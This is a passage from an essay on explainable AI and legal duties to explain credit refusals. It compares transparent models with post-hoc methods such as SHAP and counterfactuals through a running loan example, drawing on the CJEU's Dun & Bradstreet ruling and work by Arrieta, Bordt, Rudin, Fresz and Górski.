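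*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines a different source of variation, the random seed used in training. It compares SHAP rankings across 100 credit card default models trained with different seeds, on the ground that notices need consistent reasons. This is a sensible check for a lender that retrains its model often, but a ranking that is identical in all 100 models could still change if the reference changes.

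### The Indian rule

The Reserve Bank of India requires lenders to give rejected loan applicants the main reasons in writing. US lenders have a similar duty to state the principal reasons, but they may first send only a notice of the right to obtain them. An Indian lender that uses a scoring model also has to decide which reasons are the main ones. Missed payments or income could come first, depending on which comparison the lender chooses.

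## Does the division settle which models can meet a legal duty to explain?

Laws in Europe and the US require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but do not specify what kind of model to use. Researchers still cite the division between transparent models and post-hoc explanations when they discuss these duties. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues encouraged this by naming regulatory compliance and understanding the model as the two goals that prevail across the audiences for explanations.

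Arrieta et al. do little to develop the point. They list papers under nine goals, but compliance isn't one of the goals, so the lists don't show which explanations have satisfied a regulator or a court. They also report that 28 of 32 sets of AI principles, from governments, companies and other bodies, include explainability, but a lender can usually ignore such principles without breaking the law.

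Arrieta et al. take their advice on choosing a model from another team's guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should work out what the application and its audience need, and prefer interpretable techniques where possible. They should choose a black box only if its greater flexibility suits the problem, and then plan who will deliver which explanations and when. This advice is sensible for developers, but it doesn't address what any law requires.

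The survey calls the GDPR's right to explanation "not-yet available". That was defensible in 2019, when legal scholars disagreed about whether the right existed. It has been out of date since 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the right exists for solely automated decisions with significant effects.

### A review that chose the taxonomy because of the law

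Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed research on AI privacy assistants, which help people decide, for example, whether an app may use their location or who should see a photo. They screened 1,697 papers and kept 39. They classified the models with the Arrieta et al. taxonomy because, they write, the GDPR and the AI Act require explanations of AI-supported decisions in some circumstances.

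| Type of method | Papers | Label in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 24 | 13 not inherently transparent, 4 partly transparent, 7 transparent |
| Clustering | 6 | Transparent |
| Rules | 4 | Transparent |
| Logic-based systems | 5 | Not inherently transparent |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | Not inherently transparent |

Four papers combine two of these types, and one doesn't specify its method. A paper is "partly transparent" if it uses several classifiers with different labels. The review's text lists the number of transparent classifiers as six in one place and seven in another, but its table of papers supports seven. The text also gives 16 as the number of papers with a transparent model, whereas 14 papers in the table use only methods labelled transparent.

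Some of the labels go beyond the taxonomy or contradict it. The survey's table of model families has no row for clustering. The logic-based group includes expert systems, which apply rules written by people. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe the earliest AI systems as easily interpretable and consider symbolic methods, such as expert systems, more explainable than neural networks. But Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, recall that the rules in expert systems became too complex for users to understand easily. Either label could therefore be right for a particular system.

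Morel and colleagues had little choice but to classify models by family, because only one of the 39 papers explicitly addresses explainability. They therefore label a decision tree "transparent" whatever its size, so their counts don't show how many of these assistants a user could understand.

They recommend inherently explainable models, such as decision trees, where the loss of quality is acceptable, and added explanations where it isn't. They concede that legal transparency requirements won't apply to most privacy assistants. The GDPR exempts people who run an assistant for private purposes on their own devices, and few assistants would count as high-risk under the AI Act. Most of the proposed assistants ask the user to confirm each decision, so the decisions wouldn't be solely automated.

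The legal reason for choosing the taxonomy therefore applies to few of the systems in the review. Morel and colleagues argue that legal principles can still guide design where they aren't binding, and that explanations may help people trust an assistant. These are reasonable design arguments for explaining more, but they don't establish a legal duty to do so.

### From a duty to explain to a class of model

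A bolder argument is that if the law requires an explanation, the model must be transparent. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to this position than Morel and colleagues, who accept post-hoc explanations as an alternative. Written while the AI Act was still a draft, the paper argues that if the final version required a strong form of explainability for high-risk systems, nobody could use black boxes for them.

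For the lender in the running example, the argument has four premises:

1. The law requires the lender to explain this refusal.
2. Explaining the refusal includes explaining how the model reached its output.
3. The explanation must be true of the model that the lender actually used.
4. Only a transparent model allows an explanation that is both true and intelligible to the applicant.

Whether the lender has a duty to explain depends on the law and the case. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can ask for an explanation if their credit assessment involved automated processing. For most privacy assistants, the argument fails at this step because no duty to explain applies.

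The lender must explain the model, but the applicant can also ask how the score affected the decision, including the role of the cut-off and anything a loan officer did. A lender could therefore publish a readable regression without having explained the refusal.

The requirement that an explanation be true has the best legal support. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a plausible account of a similar model is not enough.

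A lender can give an intelligible explanation without using a transparent model. Suppose it uses a random forest and writes, "With no missed payments, we would have approved your loan." The applicant can understand this, and the lender can check it by running the forest once with that change. A transparent model also doesn't guarantee an intelligible explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that people who aren't experts may need post-hoc explanations to understand a logistic regression, and the CJEU held that disclosing a complex formula is not enough by itself.

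The law can still force a lender to give up a particular black box. Complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain, so a lender that can't truthfully and intelligibly explain what its random forest did has to change something. Replacing the forest with a small regression may be the cheapest solution. A lender that could explain its forest adequately could keep it under the same law.

Using a transparent model also does not guarantee that a lender has met a legal duty to explain. A regression with 200 engineered features belongs to a transparent family, but an applicant who receives its weights learns almost nothing from them.

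### Three letters to the refused applicant

The judgment allows a more direct test, which is to write the explanation and check whether it meets the standard. The applicant must be able to tell which personal data the lender used, understand how those data led to the result, and use the explanation to contest the decision. The CJEU also cites official guidelines under which controllers should find "simple ways" to convey the reasoning or the criteria.

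Suppose the lender uses the logistic regression and considers three letters:

- **The equation.** "Your log-odds of repayment are −1 + 0.04 × income − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address = −1.3. We require at least 0."
- **A list of attributions.** "Missed payments: −1.35. Income: −0.6. Years at address: −0.3." These are SHAP values, calculated for an average borrower with an income of 45 thousand euros, 0.5 missed payments and six years at the address.
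- **A checked counterfactual.** "We used your income, your missed payments and your years at your address. With one missed payment instead of two, we would still have refused. With none, we would have approved the loan." The lender has confirmed both statements by running the model.

| | Equation | Attributions | Checked counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of the model? | Yes | Yes, relative to the average borrower | Yes, for the cases tested |
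| Names the data used? | Yes | Yes, in this case | Yes, in its first sentence |
| Can most applicants follow it? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Says what would change the result? | Only after a calculation | No | Yes |
| Possible with a random forest? | No | Yes | Yes |

The equation is the most complete of the three, but as it stands it would probably fail. The lender could object that three terms don't make a complex formula. That is arguable, but few applicants know what log-odds are. A small change in presentation would fix this. Multiplied by ten, the terms become points:

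−10 (everyone starts here) + 12 (income) − 18 (missed payments) + 3 (years at address) = −13

The lender could state in the letter that approval requires at least 0 points and that each missed payment subtracts 9. The applicant could then work out the effect of almost any change, which they couldn't do with either of the other letters. This letter would probably meet the standard, but the lender can write it only because its model is a short sum, and a letter covering 200 features would be far too long.

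The letter that lists the attributions is the weakest. An applicant would probably read −0.3 for years at the address as a penalty for those three years, although the equation adds 0.3 for them. The −0.3 means only that the average borrower gets more for years at the address. With a poorer comparison group, the letter would list income as a point in the applicant's favour. The letter also omits the cut-off.

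The Vienna court had asked the CJEU whether people must be told how each input influenced their rating. The CJEU's answer referred to procedure and principles and didn't adopt the court's list, so it neither required attributions nor ruled them out. A lender could include them in an adequate letter if it explained the comparison in words.

The counterfactual is closest to what the CJEU said a court *could* find sufficient, so a court might still want more, such as the cut-off or the effect of the applicant's income. The letter also doesn't help the applicant find out whether the missed payments are really theirs. They would need a separate part of the right of access for that.

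Under the survey's taxonomy, the counterfactual would be a post-hoc explanation and the equation would be the transparent model itself. But by the judgment's standard, a letter giving the counterfactual is better than one giving the equation, until the lender rewrites the equation.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Even if the letter is true, the lender may have chosen its explanation because it was hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues base their case against post-hoc explanations on this problem. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, where the provider and recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. Their standard example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. A bank that expects the applicant to use the explanation against it has a reason to provide one that gives the applicant little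 basis for a challenge.

The bank can influence the explanation through the choice of method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model and the comparison data. Bordt and colleagues show how much room this leaves:

- On German credit data with 20 features, a single method found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- On the same data, boosted trees were right on 76% of test cases and logistic regression on 74%. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression.
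- On medical data about diabetes, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same.
- On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of an accurate model were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

The breast cancer result means that a judge can't tell from a sensible-looking explanation whether the model behind it is any good, even if SHAP described both models accurately.

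Bordt and colleagues then point out that an examiner, such as a regulator, can check the explanations only if she can run the model on cases of her choice. If she can, they argue, she no longer needs the bank's explanations, because she can test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on her own data. This is good advice for a regulator, but the applicant usually can't run the model and still needs a letter explaining the decision.

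Their argument is strongest against attributions, where the bank can change the apparent reason by changing the comparison. It is weaker against checked counterfactuals. A bank that can choose among 100 true statements has a lot of discretion, but a rule could limit it, for instance by requiring banks to report the effect of correcting each feature separately.

Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism wouldn't apply to transparent models, but they know of no research that has tested such models in adversarial settings. The lender's regression suggests that some of it would still apply, because several different changes would have led to approval. A lender that wanted to avoid a dispute about the missed payments could truthfully mention only that 16 years at the same address would have been enough. It could also choose its regression for the reasons it would put in the letters,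 since regressions that fit past borrowers equally well can yield different reasons. But an examiner with the regression formula can work out the alternatives in a few minutes and see what the lender left out, whereas with a forest she would need many runs or a special search program.

This supports Rudin's position that organisations should use only interpretable models for certain high-stakes decisions if those models perform as well as black boxes. Consumer credit suits such a rule because the best transparent models predicted default almost as well as the black boxes on the public credit datasets. The rule would also take effect before anyone was refused credit, whereas a right to an explanation helps only people who ask for one.

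But Rudin is proposing a new rule that is in neither the GDPR nor the AI Act. A legislator who adopted it would also have to define "interpretable" for each use. A list of permitted model families would allow the 200-feature regression but exclude a tree ensemble that someone could rewrite exactly as readable curves and heatmaps.

Leonelli proposes a way to extend built-in transparency to systems that include large language models. Experts first build a Bayesian network, which belongs to one of the survey's six transparent families. A language model reads the documents and suggests values for the network's variables. The network then calculates the probabilities and sends back inconsistent values to be rechecked, and a language model puts the result into words. In the loan example, the applicant could dispute one value, such as the number of missed payments, or one link, such as the effect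 of the address on the risk.

The design is still conceptual, and Leonelli describes the translation from text to variables as its least certain part. If the language model misread a bank statement, the network's reasoning could be transparent but based on a false fact. Leonelli also claims that post-hoc methods can't support a real challenge, because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model. That holds for a challenge to the model's reasoning, but an applicant who learns that the loan decision depended on a missed payment can dispute the payment itself, even if the model is a black box.

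### Choosing explanations by legal purpose

The loan letter is only one of the explanations a lender may need. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compare different fields of European and German law and conclude that each requires explanations with different properties. Company directors who rely on a model's recommendation need to check whether it is plausible, because they remain responsible for the decision and may have to compensate the company for a bad one. Applicants want to question a result that went against them. Directors and applicants both need explanations of individual outputs. For product safety and product liability, developers and operators need a global explanation, because these fields concern the whole model.

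Fresz and colleagues describe explanations by 17 properties, 12 of which come from an earlier review. Some of these properties conflict. They call a transparent model a complete explanation of itself by definition, but completeness conflicts with compactness (the size of an explanation) and context (its relevance to the user). The lender's equation is complete, and an auditor might want exactly that. For the applicant's letter, the CJEU gives more weight to compactness and context.

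Fresz and colleagues add properties of the process around the explanation, such as whether someone can save it for later examination. This is important for a checked counterfactual because, if the lender retrains its forest every month and keeps no old versions, nobody can confirm by the time the applicant complains what the model would have done if the applicant had a clean record.

Fresz and colleagues also find that existing methods don't fully meet the legal requirements, especially for correctness and for estimates of how certain an explanation is. The law may therefore require an explanation that no existing method can fully provide. A legal need for an explanation doesn't settle which model to use either. In company law, they report, many scholars see no problem with directors using a black box if they monitor it properly and its results are correct. Others argue that a decision based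 on an unexplained recommendation lacks a proper foundation and breaches the director's duty of care.

Beaudouin and colleagues turn a similar idea into a procedure. An organisation first considers the context, including the audience, the possible harm and the law. It then looks at the available technical tools, and finally chooses how much to explain about the whole system and about individual results. A court hearing a lawsuit over a serious accident might need the source code and the training data. The driver of a partly automated car may only need to know that the car hasn't recognised a cyclist.

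The last step in this procedure also considers costs, of which Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds. They argue that explanations are useful to society only if the total benefits exceed the costs. That is a sensible test for a legislator deciding which duties to create, or for a company that wants to explain more than it must. A lender can't use it to decide whether to give an explanation that the law already requires, but the procedure can still help the lender choose between two lawful letters.

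Neither framework gives transparent models automatic priority. When a lender explains a refusal to an applicant, both would lead it to consider who the explanation is for and what purpose it serves before choosing a method, which the division alone doesn't do.

### Justifying the refusal

Górski thinks much of this debate is about the wrong thing, because technical explanations of credit scores create a "regulatory fiction" in which lenders formally comply but consumers learn nothing they can act on. He cites studies in which people were unsure how to interpret LIME and SHAP output, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they were used to. His criticism also applies to transparent models, because even these usually take some skill to understand.

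Górski instead proposes "justifiable AI", which he bases on the distinction between how people reach a decision and how they defend it. A judge's ruling has to set out the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects it to record her moods or brain activity. Górski also compares a credit score to expert evidence. A court can't simply write that an expert decided the case, and a bank shouldn't be able to write that about a score.

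The lender might justify its decision to the refused applicant by saying that two recent missed payments are a serious warning sign under its contract terms, that the applicant's income leaves little room for the new instalments, and that nothing else in the file outweighed either fact. The applicant and the bodies that supervise lenders should be able to examine this argument. It is then up to them, and to the courts in a dispute, to decide whether the reasons are good enough.

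The proposal covers much of what the division leaves out, including whether a feature is relevant and how the score fits into the whole decision. It also suits the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. But a good argument for a refusal may have nothing to do with what caused it. Suppose the forest rejected the applicant because of their address, and a member of staff later wrote a persuasive letter justifying the refusal by the missed payments. Those payments may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but if the forest would have rejected the applicant without them, the letter misstates the reason for this refusal.

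A judge's written reasons can also differ from her real ones, but an appeal court can review the facts and the law for itself. The directive allows a loan applicant to ask the lender for a review, but the applicant usually has no comparable way to get the decision made again. The CJEU requires the controller to explain what it "actually applied", so the controller cannot justify a decision by describing a better procedure than the one it used.

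In some passages of his paper, Górski presents justification as the superior standard, but in the abstract he calls for both a technical explanation and a legal justification. The second position is more convincing. The lender would first run the model to find out whether the missed payments made the difference, and then explain why it is fair to count them. Górski suggests that a language model could draft such letters, but warns that the drafts might contain invented facts. He and his colleagues are working on adding logical rules to help prevent this.

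### What the division can contribute

An authority investigating the applicant's complaint can use the division to decide what evidence to request. If the lender says its model is transparent, the authority can ask for the fitted model and the meaning of every feature, then recalculate the score of 0.21. It can also check the letter against the formula for any factor the lender left out. If neither the authority's staff nor the lender's can explain the features, they learn little about the model from the label "transparent".

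If the lender uses a black box, the authority should also ask for the method that produced the explanation, its settings and comparison group, and access to the version of the model that scored the applicant. It can then test the statements in the letter, along with a few changes to the applicant's data that the lender didn't mention. An explanation that nobody can check this way is weak evidence of the procedure the lender actually applied.

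The division also gives the authority a reason to ask why the lender chose a black box, the random forest, over a transparent model. A lender that has compared the forest with a carefully built transparent model can show how much accuracy it would lose by switching. A small loss doesn't make the forest unlawful, but the lender would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have given a clearer explanation.
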